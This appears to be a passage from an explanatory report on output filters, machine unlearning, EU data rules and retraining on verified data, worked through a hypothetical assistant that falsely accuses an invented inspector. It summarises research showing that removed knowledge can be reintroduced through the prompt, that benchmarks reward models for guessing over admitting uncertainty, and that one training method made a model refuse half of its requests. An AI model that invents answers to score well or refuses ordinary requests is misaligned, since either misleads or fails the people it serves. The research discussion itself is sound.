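Dialects need a different test, because a filter might react to unusual spelling rather than to the dialect itself. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, adds random typos to a standard English prompt until it differs from the original as much as the dialect version does. If the filter blocks the dialect version more often than the misspelt one, spelling alone can't be the reason.

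The meaning of a slur can depend on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some hateful and some used with pride by the groups they target. None reliably agreed with annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An operator who adds a sentence to a guard model's policy should therefore test whether its decisions change.

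Sexuality and health are sensitive for a similar reason, since ordinary information about them shares vocabulary with prohibited content. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on sentences from the web. The table shows the share of sentences the models flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mention.

| Guard model | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
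|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. They are also not error rates, since web pages that mention women may contain more sexual material. But many of the flags were probably mistakes. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged, although the researchers had chosen many of those sentences because the systems disagreed about them.

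Qwen3Guard marked a sentence describing how to examine a wart as controversial. Similar errors could lead a government assistant to withhold answers about contraception or changing the gender on an identity card. The operator can test for this by changing only the person in a response, for example from a man to a woman, and checking whether the filter's verdict changes.

Small groups rarely appear in a random sample, so staff have to collect or write examples for them. If the filter finds 45 of 50 uncommon names, its recall on such names could be from 78% to 97%. If it finds 450 of 500, the range narrows to 87% to 93%.

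### A test report template

The example entries below are for the assistant's personal-data filter.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, filter and policy; threshold; dates | Model 4, filter 3, policy 7; threshold 0.7; November 2026 |
| Traffic | Responses checked and flagged | 1,000,000 checked, 5,975 flagged |
| Precision | Flags reviewed, number right, 95% interval | 400 reviewed, 66 right: 16.5% (13% to 20%) |
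| False alarms | Monthly number and share of acceptable responses | About 4,990, or 0.5% |
| Audit of misses | Checks, misses found and weight in each score group | 10,000 highest-scoring: 16 found, weight 1; 38,000 others: none found, weight 26 |
| Estimated misses | Weighted total and upper limit | 16, with an upper limit of 94 |
| Recall | Estimate, and value at the upper limit for misses | 98%; 91% at the upper limit |
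| Label quality | Agreement between reviewers; random recheck; planted misses found | 96% agreement; 500 items rechecked; 47 of 50 planted misses found |
| Other filters | Misses they share; false alarms with all filters running | Second detector also missed 9 of the 16; 3.1% of acceptable responses flagged |
| Groups | Recall and false positive rate by language, dialect, type of name and topic, with sample sizes | Recall for uncommon names: 90% (450 of 500) |
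| Decision | What changes, who is responsible, date of next test | Add training examples with uncommon names; privacy team; retest in January |

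## Using a filter until the next retraining

A filter doesn't change the model, but retraining costs too much to repeat for every complaint. The operator therefore has to decide how long a filter can substitute for retraining, and whether it can do so permanently.

### Suppression and removal

Researchers and policymakers often use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call them removal and suppression. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the model's weights. Suppression only keeps content out of responses, which is all an output filter can do.

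Removing a fact from a model is difficult because the model doesn't store facts in separate records, as a database does. Nobody can find the weights that hold one person's address and delete only those. The reliable method is to delete the address from the training data and retrain the model from scratch.

Methods that need less computation than full retraining don't help much with current language models. One organises the original training so that a later deletion requires repeating only part of it. The developer has to plan for this from the start, so it can't help with an existing model, and Bogen and colleagues consider it very expensive for large ones. Another adjusts the existing weights until the model is provably similar to a retrained one, but nearly all such methods are for classifiers.

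Further training usually suppresses what an existing model has learned without removing it. If a developer fine-tunes a model until it stops repeating a false story, as noyb asked OpenAI to do for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the original training data still influences the weights.

The right remedy depends on the complaint. A person who never agreed to the use of their data in training gains little from a filter, because the operator has still used the data. If the assistant falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person mainly needs the accusations to stop, and a filter can stop them sooner than retraining can. EU law has accepted suppression before. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

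### Why a false claim can survive retraining

Jan Zych is an invented building inspector who reported a colleague for forging permits. The hypothetical assistant names Zych in 400 responses a month, and in 10 of them it says he forged the permits himself. He complains and sends the operator a link to a newspaper article with a misleading headline.

If the operator deletes the article and retrains the model, the model may still learn the accusation from other pages that repeated it. Suppose the training data contains ten copies, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that the search misses at least one copy is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

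The accusation could come back even if staff found every copy. Many articles about forgery trials name the defendant, so a model that has learned only that Zych's name is linked to a trial may guess that he was the defendant. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can produce a phone number that its developer deleted from the training data, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

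Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all have Creative Commons licences. The training set contains people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. The model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

Deleting more data makes a repeat less likely but does more damage. If the operator deleted every page that mentions Zych, the assistant would have no information about the permits he signed. Deleting one set of facts can also change a model's answers about others that seem unrelated, and the developer can't reliably predict which ones.

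### Content that comes back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that filters would still be needed even if knowledge could be removed perfectly from a model. Their reason is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task or concept from the text in its prompt. If a user puts the deleted knowledge into the prompt, the model can use it as though it had never forgotten it.

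They give the example of a developer who wants a model that can't discuss tigers and removes every mention of them from the training data. The model can still discuss cats, and it still has the concepts "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other things, such as zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and then the model couldn't discuss zebras either.

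The same reasoning applies to bombs, since a user can describe one under another name to a model that knows enough chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must keep filtering both prompts and responses. They don't expect filters to catch everything either, because whether a text is acceptable can depend on its context.

The argument is convincing within its limits, but the paper supports it only with examples, not experiments. Removal could still stop less knowledgeable people if users must supply much of the missing information, because someone who has to explain half the chemistry to the model needs to know that half already.

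Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy, where the argument is weaker. If a resident types in a neighbour's address and the assistant repeats it, the resident learns nothing new. Later that year, Bogen and colleagues described a case in which the user does learn something. A user gives a retrained model some public details about a woman and asks about her health. The model combines those details with patterns from other training data about similar people to infer her condition, although her own records are no longer in the training data.

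That paper extends the argument to privacy, but it isn't an independent check, since five of *UnUnlearning*'s nine authors also worked on it.

In the hypothetical assistant, the accusation is most likely to reappear through a retrieved document. If the misleading article about Zych is in the assistant's search index, the system will add it to the prompt, and even a newly retrained model will repeat the accusation.

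### The French guidance

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, explains how to choose between retraining and filtering under the current GDPR. The guidance covers requests from people who want an AI developer to correct, erase or stop using their data.

The operator first finds out where the problem is. The GDPR's rights cover the training data, and also the model unless it is anonymous, meaning nobody can extract personal data from it. CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous. But a wrong answer can come from another part of the system, such as a web search or a collection of documents. In that case the operator can correct the document and may not need to change the model.

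Next, the operator checks whether the model holds the person's data. Since the operator usually can't look anyone up in the weights, CNIL recommends a set procedure for testing the model with carefully chosen prompts. The person can help by sending the prompts that produced the answer. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out that the model holds the data, the operator should say so.

The operator then weighs the possible harm to the person against the cost of a remedy. CNIL's examples of harm include a model that falsely attributes a crime to someone or presents a living person as dead. In another CNIL example, a politician or other public figure asks for erasure from a language model that correctly describes public figures' jobs, and retraining would be very expensive. The developer may in principle refuse. But if an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim,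 the developer must in principle offer a solution.

If a remedy is due and the operator still has the training data, CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy because it corrects or erases the data in the model itself. The operator can retrain periodically and handle many requests in one run. It has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person. A developer that supplies its model to others must also send them the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

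A filter can cover the time until the next training if no retraining is planned or possible within those three months. It can also replace retraining that would be disproportionate, either for now or permanently. In the second case, the operator has to show that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that users can't get around it.

No filter could meet that standard if it were taken literally, so regulators will presumably accept something less. CNIL gives no figure for recall and no maximum interval between trainings, and an operator could exploit the missing time limit by scheduling its next training years ahead. CNIL does warn that as removal techniques improve, operators may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

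### General rules and lists of names

CNIL prefers filters with general rules to lists of the people who have complained. If an assistant has no reason to produce personal data, the filter should detect and mask everyone's. If that isn't possible, the operator can use a list, but must keep it secure and check what information the filter's behaviour reveals.

A list of blocked names can reveal who is on it. Suppose someone asks the assistant about 500 building inspectors, and it answers normally about all of them except Zych, whom it refuses to discuss. The refusal suggests that Zych has complained, which he may not want people to know. Users discovered OpenAI's blocked names in much the same way. A rule that deletes unsupported accusations against anybody doesn't single him out.

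Lists also have to store the content they suppress. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognise and remove copies. Similarly, a rule that blocks the accusation against Zych has to keep it in a file with his name, even though he asked the operator to get rid of it.

General rules don't cover every case, however. The assistant has to name officials, so it can't mask all names, and its general rule on accusations has already missed this one. The filter therefore needs a temporary rule specific to Zych.

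### How long the wait is

The time between trainings largely determines how long filter rules stay in force. Suppose staff close the training data one month before they release each new model. A request that arrives just before the data closes waits one month, and one that arrives just after waits for the following release.

| Retraining | Shortest and longest wait | Average wait | Requests that wait more than three months |
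|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1 to 2 months | 1.5 months | None |
| Every 3 months | 1 to 4 months | 2.5 months | 33% |
| Every 6 months | 1 to 7 months | 4 months | 67% |
| Every 12 months | 1 to 13 months | 7 months | 83% |

The hypothetical operator would miss the one-month limit for most requests even if it retrained every month. If it retrained every six months, it would also miss the extended limit for two requests in three. It therefore needs filters with any realistic retraining schedule.

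Retraining more often shortens the wait but raises the cost per request, because each run handles fewer requests. If 20 requests arrive each month, a run every six months would handle 120, while a monthly run would handle 20.

### Zych's request from week 1 to month 6

The operator retrains every six months, and Zych's request arrives five months before the next release.

| Time | What the operator does |
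|---|---|
| Week 1 | Confirms the error, removes the misleading article from the search index, and blocks Zych's name |
| End of week 2 | Replaces the name block with a rule that deletes only the false claim |
| End of month 1 | Has replied to Zych |
| End of month 4 | Closes the corrected training data |
| Month 5 | Retrains the model, tests it and releases it with the rule still on |
| Month 6 | Decides whether to keep the rule |

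In week 1, staff turn off document retrieval and ask the model about Zych. It still repeats the accusation, so removing the article from the index isn't enough. The assistant's policy allows a name block for up to 14 days when deleting the claim has failed, as it has here. Over two weeks, the block stops about 5 false responses and 180 acceptable ones.

The narrower rule matches a claim that Zych forged permits only when the response also mentions his profession or town, so it doesn't affect other people with his name. It doesn't match the true claim that he reported the forgery. If the rule catches 90% of the false claims, about one false response a month gets through, or four or five by the end of month 5, compared with about 50 without a filter.

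Extending the deadline to three months wouldn't help the operator, because the retraining isn't until month 5. The operator should reply within the first month and tell Zych that it has removed the article from the index and will leave it out of the next training data, that the current model still holds the accusation, and that a filter will suppress the accusation until the retraining.

After retraining, staff ask the new model 1,200 questions about Zych with retrieval and the filter turned off. The old model accused him in 2.5% of the responses that named him, so it would have given about 30 false answers. If the new model gives none, the rule of three puts its rate below 0.25%, or less than one false response a month at the current volume. The new model without the filter is then probably at least as good as the old model with it.

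A second test follows from Shumailov and colleagues' argument. Staff paste the misleading headline into the prompt and ask who forged the permits. If the model accuses Zych, staff check that the general rule on accusations deletes the claim.

If both tests go well, the operator runs Zych's rule in shadow mode for a month and then deletes it, along with the stored accusation. If the new model still accuses him, the operator leaves the rule on, searches the training data for copies that staff missed, and tells Zych that the correction hasn't worked yet.

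### The proposed EU rule on sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special categories of personal data, which include data about health, religion, ethnicity and political views, except in listed cases. Training data taken from the web almost inevitably contains some. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a new exception for AI as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

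Under the conditions in a new Article 9(5), developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. EU law would then expressly accept suppression as a substitute for removal.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since narrowed the exception. The May column below follows a draft in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the October column follows Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu, 2026) compares the Commission's text with the Council's earlier changes.

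| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Sensitive data left in the data or model that the developer didn't aim to use | Only "incidental and residual" sensitive data | Only incidental, residual data that nobody collected on purpose |
| First duty on finding it | Remove it | Erase it | Delete it |
| When suppression is enough | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort | Deletion isn't technically possible |
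| What suppression means | Keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | Also protect it from further use | Keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Checks | No specific duty | Regular tests of the safeguards, with full records | Not mentioned in Cornelißen's account |

The October wording on when suppression is enough looks stricter than May's, but Cornelißen may simply have shortened it.

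Whether a filter is enough depends largely on what counts as disproportionate effort. An explanatory passage in the Council of the EU's May draft gives the example of memorised data whose erasure would require "re-engineering" the model. If retraining counts as re-engineering, a filter would be enough in most cases, which would reverse CNIL's order of preference. But an operator that retrains every six months anyway would find it hard to argue that leaving a few records out of the next run takes disproportionate effort. A sensible reading would be that the operator may use a filter until the next run but should leave the records out of that run.

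The May draft also excludes sensitive data that users type into prompts, so the exception wouldn't cover a resident who mentions an illness when asking about disability benefits. Nor would it help with Zych's complaint, because an accusation of forgery isn't in one of the special categories.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and will negotiate it with the European Parliament and the Commission (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the text could still change.

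### The case for and against the exception

Supporters of the exception have a strong practical argument that a strict reading of Article 9 could make training on web data unlawful however careful the developer was, because no developer can check billions of web pages perfectly before training. ztfr.eu, which is otherwise critical of the package, accepts that this is a real problem. The International Center for Law & Economics recommended adopting the exception, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Irish minister Helen McEntee defends the Council's whole position as simplifying the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

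Some critics object to a special rule for AI. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia argued that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. A hospital database that accidentally contained somebody's religion, for example, would not get an exception.

Others accept the aim but find the wording too vague. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer scope in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides. ztfr.eu points out that the proposal doesn't define "disproportionate effort" or "effective protection", and that developers have little guidance on erasing data from a trained model. The Council's changes address some of these concerns, but a duty to test a filter regularly means little unless the law or a regulator decides how many misses are acceptable.

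In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the Council's first changes in March but still called for rejecting the whole package.

The harshest criticism concerns a neighbouring article, 88bis, which would let developers rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the article would require no real safeguards beyond those already in the GDPR. Cornelißen is less critical because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. noyb also lists Germany among the supporters in the vote, while Cornelißen, citing netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

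For someone whose diagnosis is in a training set, the main risk in Article 9(5) is that developers filter the diagnosis permanently instead of removing it. The filter would have to work in every product that uses the model, for as long as anyone uses the model, and it would no longer protect the diagnosis if the developer released the weights. Parliament could reduce this risk by allowing a filter only until the next full training, when developers would have to remove the data.

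## Retraining on verified data

The operator can remove the accusation against Jan Zych from the model only if it prepares the next release correctly in month 4, when it closes the training data. Deleting one misleading article is a small part of that work. Staff also have to decide which other documents to trust, correct the errors they have confirmed since the last release, and choose how to train the new model.

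### Full retraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. In fine-tuning, training continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions with good answers. Full retraining repeats both stages from the beginning.

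Only full retraining without the content counts as removal, since fine-tuning leaves the old data's influence in the weights. If a document entered the model only during fine-tuning, however, the operator can return to the pretrained weights and repeat the fine-tuning without it. An office that builds its assistant on a downloaded model can remove its own documents this way, but not anything the developer used in pretraining.

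### Building the dataset

For the hypothetical assistant, the work has six steps:

1. Choose sources. Statutes and official pages supply the facts, and the model also needs ordinary text to learn the language. In an account of its privacy practices, OpenAI (2025) lists types of site that it excludes before training, such as those that mainly collect personal data.
2. Check the statements or labels. Experts check anything that could cost a resident money or a legal right, and a tested automatic checker handles the rest.
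3. Record each item's date and origin. A fee needs a start date, and a practice question made from a document needs that document's identifier.
4. Apply corrections and deletions. When staff delete the article about Zych, the identifiers also lead them to summaries made from it, which a search for Zych's name could miss.
5. Remove duplicates. OpenAI does this partly to make its models less likely to learn about private individuals.
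6. Hold out a test set. Staff should do this after removing duplicates, or copies of test items may remain in the training data.

The test set needs questions about facts in the training data, phrased in new wording, to measure what the model learned. It also needs questions about facts that are not in the training data, to measure how often the model makes something up.

Experts can't check everything, since a million statements at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Suppose 2% of those statements are false, and an automatic checker rejects 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Of the 933,000 statements that remain, 2,000 are false, or about 0.2%. The checker also discards 49,000 true statements, which may well include rare facts that appear nowhere else.

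### Using the filter's log

The filter's log records mistakes the current model makes on residents' questions. A reviewer's verdict determines how the operator can use each entry.

| Verdict | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The question, with a correct answer that staff write from the source |
| False alarm | The original response, as an example of an acceptable answer |
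| Unsupported, but possibly true | Nothing until staff find evidence |
| Miss found in an audit | The question with a correct answer, and the missed text as a new example for the detector |

Reviewing 400 personal data flags a month, as in the earlier audit, would give about 396 confirmed errors and 2,004 false alarms in six months. The false alarms are useful for training too, because a model trained only on the errors might stop giving out any phone numbers, even the passport office's. Training on unreviewed flags would be worse, since most of them are wrong. Training the model directly on the filter's score is a different practice with its own risks.

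The log also contains the private numbers that the filter masked. Staff have to mask them again before adding the entries to the dataset, or the next model could learn them.

### One detector in two places

An operator might also use the detector that already checks responses to clean the training data. The Privacy Filter, for example, could do both, and OpenAI has used it to mask personal data in training text.

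Suppose the training data contain 1,000 private phone numbers, 50 of them written out in words, and the detector finds all except those 50, a recall of 95%. After cleaning, only the 50 remain. If the model repeats them in the same form, an output filter that uses the same detector will miss them all, so its recall on the remaining numbers is zero. A different detector that recognised 30 of the 50 would let only 20 through.

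The same problem affects false statements. A checker that relies on an outdated page will accept the old fee listed there both in training data and in responses. The two checks should use different sources or methods, and people should review a random sample of what both let through.

### Rewriting documents instead of discarding them

A document with one private phone number may also contain a lot of useful text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) describe using a language model to rewrite each document to remove unwanted content and keep everything else.

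Researchers compared a prompted Gemini Pro 1.5 with a commercial service that finds personal data using patterns and small classifiers. The test had more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 kinds of personal data. Gemini removed 99% of the items, while the service detected 53%. Precision, which the researchers measured only for numbers, was 80% for Gemini and 52% for the service. Gemini Pro 1.5 had written the test sentences, which may have made them easier for it.

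In a second experiment, the researchers tested what models learned from the cleaned data. They generated descriptions of 10,000 invented companies, treated the current chief executive's name as public and the incoming chief executive's as private, and trained small Gemini models on three versions of the data.

| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
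| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The service redacted every name, so the model learned neither public nor private facts. Rewriting preserved about three quarters of the accuracy on public facts without revealing any private ones.

Rewriting data takes a lot of computation, up to about a third as much as a full training run on the same data. A smaller Gemini model outperformed Gemini Pro after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, so rewriting could take much less computation. In a test on 1.2 million lines of code, some rewrites replaced a variable name with a placeholder, which can break a program.

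Jiang and colleagues tested removing personal data and offensive language, but not correcting false statements. A model asked to correct old fees might replace one wrong fee with another unless the operator supplies the current list. Rewritten documents, like rewritten responses, also need to be checked for invented details.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested the simpler approach of discarding documents. They used a classifier to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both datasets had the same number of examples, so the filtered model didn't have less to learn from.

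A model trained on filtered data answered 30.8% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, compared with 33.7% for one trained on unfiltered data. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't fall significantly, and the maths results were noisy. The model trained on unfiltered data scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much filtering would achieve in a model that scored much higher without it.

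A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. But when the researchers added the prompted classifier as a second step after the small one, the score on dangerous questions of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. An operator should therefore test a data-cleaning classifier on documents from its own collection.

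### Why true data don't guarantee true answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a pretrained model may have to invent facts even if every statement in its training data is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which nobody can work out from a general rule. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that facts it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

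The Good–Turing estimate from statistics implies that if 20% of the factual statements in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements it has never encountered. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so about 20% of its statements of this kind will be made up.

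For at least 99% of possible training sets, and under an assumption about how evenly the unseen facts are spread, the simplest version of the bound is:

invention rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. False statements about lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so the third term nearly vanishes. But for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is about 82 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

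In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly OpenAI researchers, extend the argument to question-answering models that can decline to answer. Their general bound has a much smaller correction for the number of falsehoods. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

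According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough, unless a further assumption about probabilities holds. Kalai and Vempala don't consider invention inevitable, because later training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in the training data. The operator should therefore state important facts in several documents, and the duplicate check should remove copies of a page but keep separate pages that give the same fee.

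### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Later training could teach the model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who choose the version with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

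If a wrong answer were penalized three points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose 2.6 points on average. The hypothetical operator can score its own test set this way, with a higher penalty for errors about deadlines than for errors about opening hours. But it can't change the benchmarks that other developers compete on. Kalai and colleagues want those main benchmarks to change, because adding another test for invented facts wouldn't offset the incentive to guess. The AA-Omniscience results show that some current models still guess often.

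### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

An operator with a few hundred corrected answers might want to fine-tune the model on them instead of waiting for a full retraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this can backfire. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers to different mixes of known and unknown questions.

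The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it answered 95.6% of a set of well-known test questions correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, it had learned all the new answers but answered 55.8% of the test questions correctly. Every training answer was correct according to the researchers' source.

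Early stopping avoided most of the damage, but mainly because the model hadn't yet learned the new facts. Leaving those facts out also worked. Neither method helps an operator who wants to teach the model a new fee.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. They trace the loss to interference between similar items. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random codes caused almost no such errors, even with a million of them. If they are right, correcting facts about some officials could make a model less accurate about others with similar names.

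Their remedy is self-distillation. They save a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then continue training and penalise the new version when its word probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. Operators that have to fine-tune on corrections should try this method and test the model on old facts as well as corrected ones.

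The most direct test of verified data comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 conversations and compared several ways of preparing the answers:

- Evidence Rewrite starts with answers that the model wrote itself and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite starts with the original human answers and keeps only the factual claims that the model can consistently recall when asked about them in different ways. It doesn't check whether they are true.

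The table shows the results when the models wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Claims supported, excluding refusals | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Checking the claims against Wikipedia helped, but matching them to what the model had already learned helped more. Much of that gain came from more cautious responses, since the model refused half of the requests and produced half as many supported claims.

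In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 39.1% when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. Most of the benefit therefore seems to require nearly all the training claims to be known, which is hard to achieve when the purpose is to correct the model. These tests used small open models, and the size of the effects could differ in the largest ones.

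Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching the hypothetical assistant behaviours, such as citing a source or declining to guess, than to teaching it new facts. New facts should be added straight away to the documents it retrieves, and to its pretraining data at the next full run.

### Training on text that models wrote

The old model wrote the responses that the log records as false alarms, and the web pages in the next training set may contain many more of its responses. Training successive generations of models on such text can cause model collapse, in which rare words and facts gradually disappear from their output.

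In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a series of simple word-prediction models, each on text generated by the one before. After 12 generations on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the training text had lost four fifths of its rare words. With 30% fresh human text in each generation, it kept three quarters of them.

Keeping only the most plausible text makes the decline worse. In another test, Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on its own output for ten generations. Keeping the half of the output that the model rated most likely preserved 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half preserved 57%. An operator that filters training text for fluency or typical wording could therefore discard the rare facts it needs.

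Le also trained OPT-125m on text about 2,000 invented people and changed some of their home cities between generations. One series restarted from the original pretrained weights each generation, and another continued from the previous generation's weights. These are the results with 30% fresh text.

| Facts changed each generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated |
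|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Continuing to fine-tune an earlier model gave more correct answers throughout, but also more outdated ones. When training used only fresh text, accuracy stayed between 52% and 55% regardless of how fast the facts changed. An operator that repeatedly fine-tunes last year's model should therefore test whether it still gives old fees or names former officials.

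Checking model-written text against outside information can prevent the decline. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that even imperfect checkers prevented it in tests on matrix calculations and news summaries. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small model write news summaries, kept the 12.5% closest to the reference summaries, and trained the model on those, repeating the process for many rounds. The model's score improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while without the check it barely changed. This is close to a best case, because an operator rarely has the right answer to compare with.

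Their mathematical analysis, which uses a much simpler model, shows that early rounds with a less reliable checker can help because the checker removes random errors. Over many rounds, however, the model converges on the checker's judgments, including the false ones. Their experiment with handwritten digits fits this, since weaker checkers led to an early plateau or even a decline. If the assistant's fact checker has the wrong appeal deadline, repeated training on the responses it approves will make the model give that deadline more consistently, so agreement tests will be less likely to catch the error.

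Researchers disagree about how much model-written text is safe to train on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion can cause collapse. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that the effect depends on the kind of text. On large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Models trained on mixtures with newly generated textbooks showed signs of collapse. The difference is probably because rephrased pages still carry information from human authors. The study covers a single round of training and measures how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true.

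The operator can reasonably train on rephrased versions of official pages, especially to state a rare fact in several ways. It should add a logged response to the training data only after checking it against a source, and should record which model wrote it. Otherwise, a model could learn the accusation against Zych from an old response, even if it never trained on the article.

### What retraining leaves to the filter

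Retraining should help most with errors that many documents repeat, such as an old fee or the accusation against Zych, provided staff find most of the copies. It can also remove much of the private data that the cleaning detector recognises. The filter still has to catch private data in formats the detector missed, and anything that enters through a prompt or a retrieved page. Anthropic's result suggests that a good deal of knowledge about prohibited instructions can remain after cleaning.

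If an official's start year appears on only one page, the model may guess the year even when the page is correct. The filter therefore has to compare the model's answer with the page or delete the answer.

The filter also has to catch answers that are wrong because a fact changed after the training data cutoff. If the passport fee rises the day after the cutoff, the new model can give the wrong fee from its release until the next model is released six months later, even if staff carefully verified the old fee.

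## Resetting the filter after the model changes

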